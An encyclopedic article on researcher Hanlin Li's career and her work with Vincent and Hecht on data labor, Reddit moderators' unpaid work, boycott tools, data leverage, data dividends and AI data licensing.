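# Hanlin Li: career and research on data labor, from Northwestern to UT Austin

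## Who is Hanlin Li, and how did she come to UT Austin?

Hanlin Li is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how those systems should be designed. She joined the School of Information at the University of Texas at Austin as an assistant professor in August 2023. She studies the data that the public produces for technology companies, including reviews, comments, edits, and the traces people leave just by using a website. Her research examines what this data is worth, who gains from it, and how the people who produce it might have a say in its use. In her *CV*, Li (2025) gives the goal as developing "more equitable and democratic data governance models".

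Suppose a diner gives a restaurant three stars on Google Maps. The rating is user-generated content, the term for posts, answers, ratings, edits and other material that users of a platform produce. The diner may only have wanted to warn the next customer, but the rating also helps Google rank restaurants and gives people a reason to use its map instead of a rival's. Producing the rating was therefore also data labor, which means any activity by which people produce data that companies use, whether or not they know it or get paid for it. Data labor is the broader term because it also includes looking up a restaurant and tapping on it without writing anything, since Google can record the tap and learn from it.

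Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use and profit from data. When a diner gives a restaurant three stars online, the platform's terms of service, which the diner accepted on opening an account, determine much of this. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is also relevant because a different design for the rating form might have led the diner to give a different score, or told them where the score would go. In 2020, Li and her doctoral advisor, Brent Hecht, published a comparison of restaurant ratings on Yelp and Google Maps.

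Few people who rate a restaurant think of themselves as working. Calling this kind of activity "labor" implies that they can reasonably expect credit, pay or a say in how the enterprise runs, and much of Li's research tries to support that claim.

### Wuhan, Shenzhen and Indianapolis

Li studied computer science at Wuhan University in China from 2009 to 2013 and wrote her bachelor's thesis on designing and building a course registration system. From 2013 to 2015 she was a user experience researcher, studying how people use products, at the Shenzhen office of Orient Overseas Container Line, a shipping company. She lists the methods she used there as log data (automatic records of what users do in a program), observation, contextual inquiry (joining people where they work and asking about a task while they do it), user testing and interviews.

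In 2015 she started a master's degree in HCI at Indiana University-Purdue University Indianapolis (IUPUI), which she completed in 2017. Erin Brady chaired her thesis committee and co-wrote all of her papers from this period. The earliest, from 2016 and 2017, take their title from a hashtag, #accessibilityFail. Li and Brady sorted photographs that people had shared of physical accessibility problems, and explored whether such posts could help to identify these problems. For example, if somebody annoyed by a ramp that ends in a step posts a picture of it, the picture can serve as a report for whoever has to fix the ramp. Li's later work starts from the same observation that what people post for their own reasons is useful to others, but there the beneficiary is usually a company, which raises more ethical concerns.

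Li pursued two more lines of research at IUPUI, both on activism. With Disha Bora, Sagar Salvi and Brady, she worked on ways to make public protest accessible to disabled people, and then studied the Virtual Disability March, a protest held online. *Slacktivists or Activists?*, the paper on the march, takes its title from a common insult for people who campaign online. It is about "identity work", the effort people put into working out and presenting who they are, in this case as activists. Li's master's thesis was about how nonprofit organizations that serve immigrants use Twitter during political conflicts, and she later wrote a paper on the same subject with Lynn Dombrowski and Brady. In 2016 she had designed and developed the website of one such organization, the Immigrant Welcome Center in Indianapolis, including its fund-raising functions.

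She also had more conventional HCI jobs in these years. As a research assistant, she developed games to help students with visual impairments expand their vocabulary. In 2017 she interned at Roche Diabetes Care, evaluating mobile tools for continuous blood glucose monitoring. The papers on the march and on the nonprofits came out in 2018, after she had left for Northwestern University, near Chicago.

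### The Northwestern doctorate

Li did her doctorate in Technology and Social Behavior at Northwestern from 2017 to 2022. Students in this joint program of computer science and communication learn to build and measure computing systems and to study the people who use them with social science methods. The program suited Li, who was trained in code but had questions about companies and the public. Her dissertation, *Understanding and Mitigating the Power Asymmetries in Tech*, collects studies of people who protest against technology companies and of volunteers who work for them, and describes its approach in the subtitle as "data labor-oriented".

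Her advisors were Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor. Hecht is a computer scientist who has held a Northwestern appointment in both computer science and communication and has led applied research at Microsoft. He worked with her from the start, and their first joint paper, on a tool for online boycotts, appeared in 2018. Chancellor, who largely studies mental health and online communities, joined the computer science faculty of the University of Minnesota while Li was still a doctoral student. She first published with Li in 2021 and co-wrote the two studies of Reddit's volunteer moderators that Li published in 2022. The other members of the dissertation committee were Darren Gergle, Loren Terveen and Nicholas Diakopoulos.

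The third recurring name is Nicholas Vincent, who was a doctoral student in Hecht's group at the same time as Li and later joined the computing science faculty at Simon Fraser University in Canada. He and Li shared first authorship of a 2019 paper on how people change their use of technology in protest. He was also the lead author of the 2021 paper on data leverage, the power the public has over companies because it supplies the data their technology depends on.

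Li's entry in dblp, a widely used bibliography of computer science, shows how closely the four have worked together. (It is titled *Hanlin Li 0001* to distinguish her from other researchers with the same name, among them an engineer at the University of Macau and a scholar of information management in Taiwan.) As of October 2025, the entry lists eight publications by Li with Hecht, seven with Vincent and five with Chancellor, counting a preprint and its published version as one and including short workshop proposals. Those with Hecht run from 2018 to 2023. Li and Vincent have continued to publish together since she moved to Texas, most recently a 2025 paper on collective bargaining over information. Most of the ideas associated with Li are therefore joint work, and in several cases someone else was the first author.

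During her doctorate, Li was also a member of the working group of the California Data Dividends Initiative in September 2019. A data dividend is a scheme to pay the public a share of the wealth that companies make from data. From 2019 to 2021 she was design chair of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a main venue for research on the social effects of algorithms, where the data leverage paper appeared. In 2020 she was a user experience research intern at Facebook in Seattle, where she studied how well people understand augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real world.

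### Berkeley, then Austin

From January to August 2023, Li was a postdoctoral fellow at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, part of the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. A contributor biography from those months, Tech Policy Press' *Hanlin Li*, already calls her an "incoming assistant professor" at UT Austin and describes her research as the study of the social and economic impact of public data, "from rating data to social media comments".

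Li had made her argument about data labor in her dissertation, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. After the release, people well beyond HCI became interested in whose writing had gone into such systems. Between January and August 2023, Li gave a talk called "Data Labor and the Labor Force behind AI" five times, to audiences that included IBM Research, Stanford's HCI seminar, the Université Libre de Bruxelles and the insurer State Farm. In February she also spoke to lawyers at a Linux Foundation summit on ethics in machine learning.

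Li started at UT Austin's School of Information in August 2023. Information schools, or iSchools, grew largely out of programs that trained librarians and archivists, and they bring together people who study how society collects, keeps and shares information. The Austin school had been a standalone school since 1948, according to The Daily Texan's *Change is essential* (2026), and had offered an undergraduate degree in informatics since 2021. Colleagues who know archives are at least as useful as engineers to a researcher studying who should control a dataset.

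On 19 February 2026 the regents of the University of Texas System approved merging the School of Information with the Department of Computer Science and the Department of Statistics and Data Sciences to form a new School of Computing within the College of Natural Sciences. In *A New School of Computing Within the College of Natural Sciences*, a message to staff and students, university president Davis promised that students would keep their existing degree programs and gain access to more courses. The university also committed to hiring for 50 faculty positions, UT Austin News reported in *UT Launches New School of Computing*. In August the College of Natural Sciences confirmed in *Newly Renamed School of Health and Human Sciences Looks to its Future* that the School of Computing would open that fall. Peter Stone, a computer scientist, heads the school, and Ken Fleischmann, who had been interim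 dean of the iSchool, chairs its Department of Information.

Fleischmann has argued for the merger on grounds close to Li's concerns. He told The Daily Texan that people need to think about the effects of technologies on society while they are building them, "because otherwise, it'll be too late". In a letter to the school's community, *New Opportunities in the School of Computing*, Fleischmann (2026) wrote that the information field brings to the new school, among other things, an understanding of data provenance (where data comes from and what has happened to it since). He was speaking as the administrator responsible for the change, and he conceded to the newspaper that most of the details were still open. It will take some years to find out whether a small department with a critical bent gains or loses influence next to a very large computer science department.

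Li was an assistant professor, the entry-level rank for American professors, at the time of the merger, according to UT Austin's *School of Information Faculty*, which lists appointments for spring 2026. The evidence for the period since the new school opened is a course listing, UT Austin School of Information's *Special Topics in Information Science*, which shows that she is scheduled to teach a graduate class in spring 2027.

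### Her lab and her classes

Li leads the People, Algorithms, and Data Lab, which has three doctoral students, Kevin Lee, Riya Sinha and Yiwei Wu. Li co-advises Kevin Lee with Min Kyung Lee, a colleague at the school. Sinha and Wu worked with Li as master's students in Austin before starting their doctorates, Sinha on independent studies and Wu on a thesis. Sinha, who has an undergraduate degree in computer science from IIIT Delhi, uses quantitative and qualitative methods to study data work in online communities, according to UT Austin School of Information's *Riya Sinha*.

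One of the lab's calls for participants sought people who had been involved in the 2023 strike at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that volunteers write and moderate. Another sought professionals in galleries, libraries, archives and museums who use Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers maintain. A third concerns how people manage and reuse the knowledge datasets that online communities create.

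She teaches courses on design and data. She taught Introduction to User Experience Design in 2023 and 2024, and an early timetable for fall 2026, UT Austin School of Information's *Summer / Fall Registration begins Monday, April 6*, lists her as teaching it again. Her graduate course, Responsible Data Management, has run every spring since 2024. The school also planned a class for fall 2026 but cancelled it because of a change in instructor availability, according to UT Austin School of Information's *INF 385T*.

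The syllabus for Li's graduate course, *Responsible data management* (Li, 2026), has three main components: consent and ownership, privacy and anonymity, and broader impact. Most of the weekly topics follow data from its producers, through the intermediaries who collect and document it, to the consumers who analyze it. Students start with Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves, and reach the fairness of datasets only in April. Covering the people who made the data before the model builders is unusual for a course on data. The reading list includes three papers that Li co-wrote, on the Stack Exchange strike, on websites' withdrawal of consent to AI data collection, and on how researchers at a leading AI conference manage their datasets. Students may use generative AI if they hand in both the raw material they gave it and the result, and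 Li treats hidden use as plagiarism.

Li has taught *Data and Society*, an undergraduate course, since 2025. In one assignment from the spring 2026 version, students work as data laborers (Li, 2026). They complete tasks such as labeling images, transcribing audio and recording speech on Google Crowdsource and Mozilla Common Voice, two platforms that gather data from volunteers to train AI models. They then write 1,500 words about the experience. In another assignment, they take an existing dataset and write a datasheet, which is a structured summary of the critical information that potential users of the data should have. Each assignment counts for 8 percent of the grade.

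## What did her doctoral research on users and volunteers find?

In her dissertation, *Democratizing Power in Tech*, Li (2022) argues that producing data is a form of labor, and that seeing it this way can help the people who do it gain influence over the companies that use it. She submitted the dissertation to Northwestern in December 2022 (her CV lists it as *Understanding and Mitigating the Power Asymmetries in Tech*). She reasons that companies could not run social platforms, search engines or rating systems without data from the public, so companies and the public in effect build these products together. Only the companies, however, decide what happens to the data and collect the profit. Li grants that most people get a free or cheap service in return, but she doubts that the exchange is even.

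Four of the six chapters in Li's dissertation are studies of users and volunteers: a survey of people who protest against technology companies, a browser tool for boycotts, and two analyses of the moderators who run Reddit's forums. The other two chapters classify kinds of data labor and review what other scholars have proposed for governing and pricing data. In that review, Li found that most proposals do not consider the interests of the people who produce data, and that those that do usually consider only their privacy. Her comparison of restaurant ratings is not part of the dissertation.

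### A browser extension for boycotts

People who boycott a large company have to remember which brands it owns, check for them before every purchase and keep up as the list changes, usually without knowing whether the boycott is having any effect. In *Out of Site*, Li, Alarcon and colleagues (2018) built a Chrome and Firefox extension that does most of this work for them.

The organizer of a boycott supplies a list of brand names and web addresses. The list for the clothing company G-III, for example, includes Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger. When a user searches on Google or Amazon, the extension compares the results with the list. Depending on the settings, it hides the matches, grays them out, moves them to the bottom of the page (on Amazon only) or adds a prompt to write to the company. If the user goes straight to a boycotted website, the extension blocks the page or redirects the user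 to the campaign's site. It does this only once an hour, so a user who tries again can still reach the site. A menu shows how many people have joined and how much the extension has changed for them, because earlier research had found that people stay with a joint effort longer when they can see its progress.

The team tested the extension with supporters of two existing campaigns. GrabYourWallet targets companies with ties to Donald Trump or his family, and Stop Animal Testing, led by the animal rights group PETA, targets cosmetics and household products. In the first trial, which lasted about three weeks, 42 people used the extension for more than a day. Of these, 26 continued into a four-week trial of an improved version, and 19 new people joined them. The extension altered 660 web pages in the first trial and 480 in the second, nearly all of them for GrabYourWallet. It also interrupted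 156 direct visits to boycotted sites. Some users ended up at a competitor. One person looking for a book got search results without Amazon and went to Barnes & Noble and AbeBooks.

Everyone in the trials had chosen to install boycott software, but 17 people exempted particular companies. Sixteen of them, about a quarter of all participants, exempted Amazon, which was one of GrabYourWallet's targets. One interviewee saw a use for the milder setting if "you just need to get some Papa John's for whatever reason".

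The trials therefore provide better evidence of what taking part in a boycott is like than of what a boycott achieves. The extension did not record purchases, and the team had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether any company lost a sale. People may have made some of the searches just to try out the software. The two campaigns also appeal to people with similar politics, and supporters of other causes might behave differently.

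The same tool could serve a boycott of businesses with Jewish or Black owners, and the team planned for this from the start. They drew up a list of four foreseeable misuses and changed the design to hinder each one, a procedure they called heuristic preventative design:

- Users might shut out all information about a company they dislike, so the extension never hides news stories or Wikipedia articles.
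- Hate groups might start campaigns, so each campaign has to be activated on a central server. The team also stopped work on a feature that would have let anyone create one.
- The software might take too many decisions away from its users, so they can exempt any company and choose among three strengths.
- Campaigns might flood a company with messages, so there is a daily limit.

The second safeguard requires someone to decide which boycotts are acceptable. Li and colleagues compare this role to Apple's control over its App Store, which is an awkward model for a tool meant to give the public more power over large companies.

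### How many people protest

The trials involved people who already supported a boycott. To find out how common such behavior is, Li surveyed American adults who use the internet, working with Vincent, Hecht and two Mozilla researchers, Janice Tsai and Jofish Kaye. Their 2019 paper, *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?*, uses the term "protest user" for anyone who stops or changes their use of a company's products because they disapprove of its values or actions. Someone who deletes Facebook over its handling of data is a protest user, and so is someone who stays but installs an ad blocker to deny it revenue.

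The main survey, from early 2019, had 398 valid responses and asked about Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Thirty percent of respondents said they were protesting against at least one of the five. Another 19 percent were not protesting but were interested in doing so, for a total of 48 percent after rounding. Facebook was the most common target, at 18 percent of respondents, followed by Apple at 12 percent and the other three companies at 5 or 6 percent each.

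Respondents could give several reasons for protesting against each company. The most frequent were that the company profits from user data (59 mentions) and privacy (57), ahead of cost (43) and the company's size (41). The first matters most for Li's argument because it suggests that some people object to the business model itself as well as to the risk of exposure. One respondent to an earlier survey in 2017 had complained of companies profiting from personal information "without giving me any financial share". The most common form of protest was to stop using the product altogether. Those who kept using it mostly turned to ad blockers, fake accounts or false data, and private browsing.

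Interest in protesting is a poor predictor of what people will do, because expressing it in a survey takes no effort. For each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, more respondents were interested in protesting than were doing so. The obstacle that interested people mentioned most often was the lack of an alternative product, which stronger feelings alone will not remove. The participants who exempted Amazon from their own boycott had much the same problem. Even the 30 percent figure is self-reported, since the survey did not observe what respondents did.

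The survey may also overstate how common protest was among American adults. Two survey firms, SurveyMonkey in 2017 and Qualtrics in 2019, recruited the respondents and used proprietary methods to make the samples nationally representative. But only 10 percent of the 2019 respondents were 60 or older, compared with 28 percent of American adults, and younger respondents were more likely to protest.

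This also complicates the comparison with 2017, when only 9 percent of 463 respondents reported protesting. Those respondents were much older, and the survey defined a boycott as stopping use or using a product "much less", whereas the 2019 definition included any change in use. Li and colleagues advise caution but think the increase is too large to be explained by the differences in method alone. Protest probably did grow, but the data cannot show by how much.

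They also connect the 30 percent to Vincent's research on data strikes, in which people withhold their data to pressure a company. According to that research, a strike by 30 percent of a platform's users can make its recommendations noticeably worse for everyone else. But the 30 percent in the survey is spread across five companies, and not even Facebook faced protest on that scale.

### One restaurant, two ratings

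Ratings are a kind of data labor that other people use directly, often without knowing how much a rating depends on the platform. Li and Hecht (2020), in *3 Stars on Yelp, 4 Stars on Google Maps*, compared restaurant ratings on the two sites and found that those on Google Maps were 0.7 stars higher on average. Higher ratings for chain restaurants on Google accounted for much of the difference.

Google's users rate restaurants higher than Yelp's do, but the gap is larger for chains than for independent restaurants, so a diner can't correct for it by subtracting 0.7 stars from every Google rating. The ranking can also change. An independent restaurant that beats a nearby chain on Yelp might be level with it on Google, or behind. Most people will not notice, since a search for somewhere to eat often shows ratings from only one platform.

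Hecht told Business Insider that the five-star scale is "a false simplicity". Two sites' average ratings can differ because different people rate on each site or because the same people apply different standards on each, and it is impossible to tell which from the averages alone. Either way, a platform that decides which rating people see first has some influence over where they eat, even though its users did the rating.

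### What Reddit's moderators do

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, each run by volunteer moderators who set the rules and decide which posts stay up and who may take part. Outsiders mostly notice moderators when they remove a comment, which leaves a "removed" label in its place, and researchers had usually measured moderation by counting such traces.

Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, used a better record, the log Reddit keeps for each subreddit of who took which action, when, and on what. Only a subreddit's moderators can read its log. The researchers obtained logs from 126 subreddits. Eighty-four of these already published their logs through a bot, and they tended to cover niche subjects or strongly oppose censorship. To balance them, the researchers wrote to the moderators of 400 randomly chosen subreddits, and 36 agreed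 to share their logs. Moderators who also worked on one of those 36 brought in six more.

The logs contained 64 kinds of action. Two of the authors and another researcher who studies moderation graded each kind by how much effort an outsider would need to notice it. Removing a comment is easy to see, but approving a post or banning a user leaves almost no trace, except to the person banned. In the median subreddit, 43 percent of human moderators' actions were invisible in this sense, and the share ranged from 9 to 94 percent across subreddits.

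Bots performed 73 percent of all the actions in the logs, and most of their actions were visible. A researcher who counts removed comments will therefore credit people with work that bots did, and miss much of what people did. The human work was also very unevenly divided. In one large news subreddit, a single moderator did 72 percent of it.

Moderators' work also affects people who never visit Reddit, because moderators decide which posts are there to collect. Researchers use these posts to study subjects such as mental health and extremism, and companies have trained language models on them. In one subreddit, the automatic filter removed nine of every ten comments, and moderators then reviewed the removed comments by hand to decide which to restore.

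Li and colleagues suggest that Reddit could make the volunteers' contribution more visible, for instance by posting how many hours a team has worked that week. They advise against publishing everything, because a moderator whose name appears beside every ban would be an easy target for harassment.

### From logs to $3.4 million

In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022), Li, Hecht and Chancellor used the same logs to estimate what it would cost to pay for this work. The logs show when a moderator completed an action but not when they began it, so to calculate hours worked, the researchers measured the time since the same moderator's previous action. If a moderator removes a comment at 9:00:00, approves a post 20 seconds later and bans a user 30 seconds after that, the approval counts as 20 seconds of work and the ban as 30. The removal has no recent action before it,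 so it is assigned that moderator's median time for removals. Any gap of more than 60 seconds starts a new series of actions, so that breaks don't count as work.

To extend the result from their sample to all of Reddit, the researchers identified 21,522 active moderators, meaning those who had posted at least one comment marked as official between November 2020 and January 2021. They used the 378 people in their sample who met this definition to build a statistical model that predicts a moderator's working time from public information, such as the number of official comments and how busy the subreddit is. With this model, they estimated that all active moderators together worked 466 hours a day, or about 78 seconds per person. But the busiest tenth of the moderators in the logs did 68 percent of the work.

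For a wage, the team looked at UpWork, a marketplace for freelancers, where the 31 content moderators based in the United States charged a median of $20 an hour. The rest is multiplication:

466 hours × 365 days = 170,090 hours a year

170,090 hours × $20 = $3,401,800

That is about $3.4 million for 2020, or 2.8 percent of Reddit's 2019 revenue, which the researchers put at $120 million. Divided evenly among the active moderators, it would come to about $158 each.

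The researchers call this a minimum because the logs do not cover answering messages from users, debating difficult cases with other moderators on Discord or Slack, or writing the bots. The estimate also excludes private subreddits. The time limit between actions probably removes some real work as well. If a moderator reads a long argument for five minutes before deciding, the estimate counts only the time a typical decision takes.

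"At least $3.4 million" is still too strong if it means that the true figure cannot be lower. The 466 hours is an estimate from a sample that was not random. When the researchers checked it by a second method, they got a range of 359 to 611 hours a day, which at $20 an hour comes to between $2.6 million and $4.5 million. The wage is also a choice, and it changes the result even more:

| Hourly rate | Annual value of 466 hours a day |
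|---|---|
| $6 (UpWork median, Philippines) | $1.0 million |
| $7.25 (US federal minimum wage) | $1.2 million |
| $10 (UpWork median, worldwide) | $1.7 million |
| $20 (UpWork median, United States) | $3.4 million |
| $26 (UpWork mean, United States) | $4.4 million |

The Philippine rate is relevant because American platforms employ many of their paid moderators there. But Li and colleagues note that UpWork's rates may be too low, because freelancers on such sites have little bargaining power. Other researchers cannot check the calculation against the logs, because the team had to keep them private to protect the moderators.

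Even if this figure were exact, it would measure only what Reddit would have to pay for the same hours, not what those hours earn the company. If the moderators of a popular subreddit left and spam took over, Reddit could lose far more in advertising than it would have to pay them. An hour spent tidying labels in a quiet subreddit might bring in nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much advertising revenue results from removing a harmful post, and suspect it may be impossible to find out.

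Li wants moderators to use the figure in negotiations. She told Northwestern University, in *Unpaid social media moderators perform labor worth at least $3.4 million* (2022), that putting a price on their work gives them leverage when they ask for better resources and tools. The paper suggests that they could demand as many hours of software engineering as they volunteer. But a price of 3 percent of revenue could also help Reddit, since it makes the volunteers look cheap to replace. The researchers consider this possibility and think Reddit is unlikely to replace its volunteers entirely, because hired staff would not know the communities as well. That knowledge is a good argument for the moderators' importance, but an hourly wage does not measure its value.

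The paper also suggests that governments could tax companies according to how much they depend on volunteers, or fund independent auditors to record volunteers' hours.

The technology writer Ovide discussed the estimate in a New York Times column, which DT Next also published as *'Unpaid labour' Recognising the work of online volunteers*. Li told Ovide that if a food bank made money from its volunteers' hours, "I don't think people would come back". Ovide agreed that some form of fair compensation was worth discussing, but came to doubt that companies should pay moderators directly. Neither the column nor Northwestern's account includes a response from Reddit.

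## What do Li, Vincent and Hecht propose that the public do with its data?

Since 2020, Vincent, Li, Hecht and their co-authors have proposed several ways for people to make technology companies negotiate over data. Reddit moderators, for example, would need such leverage even if they knew that their work would cost $20 an hour. People could already withhold their data or take it to a competitor. Other proposals depend on new taxes, new contracts or a change in antitrust law.

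### Three ways to use data as leverage

According to *Data Leverage* (2021), by Vincent, Li and colleagues, a group exerts data leverage when it uses data to harm a company's technology or help a competitor's, or threatens to. The paper, which Vincent led, draws on earlier research to compare three "data levers": data strikes, conscious data contribution and data poisoning.

People who join a data strike withhold or delete their data, but they don't have to give up the service entirely. A Facebook user can ignore sponsored posts and still message relatives, and an Amazon customer can keep buying but stop writing reviews. The strikers themselves usually lose the most, because a system with less data about them serves them worse. Deleting old data also requires a legal right, such as the one in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it achieves little if the company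 keeps a model that it trained on the deleted data. Regulators can order companies to delete such models too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

The main objection to data strikes is that data has diminishing returns. A film recommender improves quickly with its first ratings, but once it has a great many, each new batch makes little difference. A small strike against a company with billions of users therefore removes only data that was adding almost nothing. Vincent and Hecht had studied this before the 2021 paper, in simulation studies that Li did not co-author.

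Conscious data contribution means giving data to a competitor, and here the same curve helps the public. In the simulations, about 20 percent of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80 percent of the best performance it could reach with everyone's data. This is also the easiest lever to use, since people can keep their old accounts. But a better recommender may not save a startup with little money and potential customers who dislike switching. Some data also loses its meaning when it moves. Li and Hecht had found, for example, that four stars on Google Maps are not the same as four stars on Yelp. Other data, such as a genetic profile, reveals things about relatives who never agreed to share it.

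Data poisoning means supplying misleading data so that a system learns the wrong things. A small group can sometimes do a lot of damage, but Vincent and colleagues rate it as the hardest lever to use and the most ethically doubtful. It often takes technical skill and coordination. It also involves deception, may break computer abuse laws, and can harm other users, for instance if the system filters hate speech or helps doctors make decisions. Companies also have a strong incentive to look for bad data, and if they find and delete it, the poisoning has only the effect of a data strike.

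People's ability to take part is also unequal. Machine learning researchers and other technologists, who are already fairly privileged, are best placed to use the more technical methods, while people with slow or capped internet connections may be unable to move large amounts of data. Hate groups could use the same tactics. Some targets are bad choices for anyone. Vandalizing Wikipedia to hurt Google, for example, would also hurt Wikipedia's readers.

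Campaigns can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), including Vincent but not Li, studied coordinated changes to data meant to alter an algorithm's behavior. In one experiment, two groups each altered some of the résumés used to train a job classifier, hoping to steer its predictions toward a job they had chosen. Groups that succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time when acting alone could drop to nearly 25 percent when another group acted at the same time. Organizers who assume theirs is the only campaign may therefore greatly overestimate its effect.

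### Six dimensions of data labor

Whether any of these levers works depends on the kind of data people produce. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent, Chancellor and Hecht, 2023), which Li led, sets out six ways in which that data varies. It also distinguishes a person's power over their own data, such as being able to delete a post, from a group's power over a company, such as being able to make it change its policy. The second kind is much harder to get.

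Suppose a plumber explains on Reddit how to fix a leaking boiler, and a company later trains a chatbot on the answer.

*Legibility* is whether people know that someone is capturing their labor. The plumber knows Reddit keeps the answer, but may not realize a website can also record which posts she reads. Li and colleagues want people to have legal rights to delete and transfer their behavior logs as well as their personal data. They also suggest tools that show people what their data is worth.

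*End-use awareness* is whether people know how companies make money from the data. If the plumber wrote the answer in 2015, she could hardly have foreseen the chatbot. Governments could make companies disclose such uses and let people opt out of AI training, with the eventual goal of an opt-in system. But greater awareness can also discourage people from contributing. Wikidata contributors have said they would lose motivation if companies used their work mainly for profit, and if many contributors to such projects stopped, the public would lose a useful resource.

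*Collaboration requirement* is whether the work involves other people. The plumber's answer is part of a conversation, and forum members who know each other can organize more easily than strangers who click on search results, but they also have more to lose by leaving. The proposed policy is therefore data portability, which would let a community move to another platform together and take its history with it.

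*Openness* is whether other people can access the data. Anyone can read the plumber's answer on Reddit, and deleting it doesn't remove the copies that companies have already downloaded. For closed data, such as search logs, Li and colleagues suggest cooperatives whose members decide together who may use it, and public meetings where companies must hear from the people who supply it. They propose less for open data. They recommend finding out which open datasets companies rely on, and concede that the people who produce them may need help from regulators.

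*Replaceability* is whether someone else could supply the same data. If a hundred people have described the same repair, the company can do without any one of them. A plumber who knows a rare type of boiler, or writes in a language with little training data, is harder to replace. Li, Vincent and Hecht therefore propose that policymakers address the inequalities, such as poor access to digital education, that keep people from developing scarce skills.

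*Livelihood overlap* is whether producing the data is part of someone's job. It is for an illustrator whose online portfolio ends up in an image generator, and Li and colleagues would give priority to consent and payment in such cases. It isn't for a plumber who gives a stranger advice that is later used to train a chatbot. But she still loses income if homeowners start asking the chatbot instead of calling her. Livelihood overlap would miss this loss because it considers only how the data was produced.

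By these measures, the plumber has little power on her own. Her forum has more because its members can act together, but their power is mostly over what they write from now on. The team chose the six dimensions to sort cases, after reviewing earlier research and discussing which distinctions mattered most. Nobody has yet tested whether a group's place on these dimensions predicts how well its campaign will do.

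### A dividend paid to everyone

Taxing the companies is one way around the weakness of individuals. In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a data dividend. Li joined the California Data Dividends Working Group that year, and in August 2020 the group circulated a plan, the *Data Dividends Working Paper*. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, published the final version in 2021 as *A Data Dividend that Works*. Yakov Feygin of the institute wrote it with Hecht, Li, Vincent and others.

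The plan would not pay people individually, because one person's data is worth very little until a company combines it with data from many others. "We must think in terms of 'our data,' not 'my data,'" Li said in the Berggruen Institute's press release. The working group also worried that a market in personal data would push poor people to sell their privacy. If people were paid by the estimated value of their data, each person's share might depend on which definition of value was chosen, a problem Vincent and Hecht (2023) examine in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*.

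The working group preferred a tax with brackets that rise with the number of Californians whose data a company stores. It would apply to the company's California revenue, since fast-growing technology companies often report little profit. A car dealer with a customer list would pay nothing, while a large social network would pay a lot. A separate flat tax would cover sales of personal data to third parties. The money would go to public goods such as education, public wifi and savings accounts, and a new Data Relations Board would study the data economy and advise the state. The group admitted that there is no exact way to set the brackets and that lobbyists would try to influence them.

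Newsom's idea had already attracted critics. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argued in *Data Dividend Proposals Would Leave Consumers as the Ones Who Pay* that the public would end up bearing the cost. This is a risk with any tax on revenue, because a platform can charge advertisers more and the advertisers can raise their prices. Bartlett Cleland of the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, objected on principle in *California "Data Dividend" Plan Would Hurt Consumers, Increase Government Power*, writing that data belongs to individuals, who should get the whole benefit themselves. The working group's answer is that an individual would find no buyer for their own data. This is a good reply about money, but it does little to address control, since a company that pays the tax can go on using people's data against their wishes.

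Counting users also works less well for AI companies, which can train on the writing of people who have never had an account with them. Vincent addressed this in June 2026 in *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, a blog post that gives his own views. He proposes presuming that a fixed share of a highly capable AI system's earnings comes from public data and taxing that share. The company could reduce its tax by proving that it licensed the data or otherwise obtained it fairly. In his example, a system earns $10 billion a year and the presumed share is half, so the company pays tax on $5 billion. If it can prove that it fairly obtained half of the data behind the system's abilities, it pays tax on $2.5 billion. Vincent acknowledges that tracing abilities to particular data will always be imperfect, and the scheme depends on auditors who can do it well enough to settle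 a tax bill.

### Licenses that forbid certain uses

A license can give people some of the control that a tax does not. Danish Contractor led *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020, presented at a conference in 2022) with seven co-authors, including Hecht, Vincent and Li. They propose licenses for AI systems and datasets with clauses on how people may use them, such as a ban on surveillance. Ordinary open-source licenses mostly let anyone use the software for any purpose. AI ethics guidelines are voluntary, but someone who breaks a license can end up in court. The researchers see licenses as an addition to legislation, and like the idea that people who create data could write their own views of acceptable use into the terms.

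Writing and enforcing a license takes legal help, however. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) includes interviews with four AI researchers and developers who had released projects under such licenses. One of them said that licensing was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have". If a machine learning entrepreneur finds it hard, the plumber on Reddit will find it harder. She also faces a problem that the four did not: a company can scrape her answer without ever agreeing to her terms, and if a court decides that training on it is fair use, the company does not need her permission under copyright law. Li took up this question in 2023 with Vincent and four others, in a proposal for a workshop of researchers, content creators and legal experts, *Can licensing mitigate the negative implications of commercial web scraping?*

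### Li's public argument about scraping

Li and Vincent wrote an essay for WIRED called "ChatGPT Stole Your Work. So What Are You Going to Do?" In her own essay, *Data Scraping Makes AI Systems Possible, but at Whose Expense?*, published in July 2023, Li argues that because companies now scrape so much of the web, "every content producer is a data worker, whether they like it or not". People can either stop sharing their work in public or let companies do as they please with it, and Li thinks they should have other options. She mentions fan fiction writers who, on learning that AI companies had scraped their stories, deleted them and filled their pages with irrelevant text. In the terms of the 2021 paper, they combined a strike with poisoning, but this also took the stories away from their readers.

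Li's preferred solution is data stewardship, which makes someone responsible for ensuring that companies use data in ways its producers accept. She treats license clauses and tools that protect an artist's style from AI models as short-term help. In the long run she wants a regular way for producers to influence companies, perhaps something like a shareholder meeting or a town hall, or an independent body that handles data on the producers' behalf. A summary of the dimensions paper from the same week, *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* by Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023), gives a practical reason for such bodies: it may be impossible to get consent from everyone who contributed to a large dataset. The summary also calls for companies to be open about where their data comes from and to share the revenue.

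A company can listen to people at a town hall and still change nothing. To have more influence, the people who produce the data must be able to withhold something the company wants.

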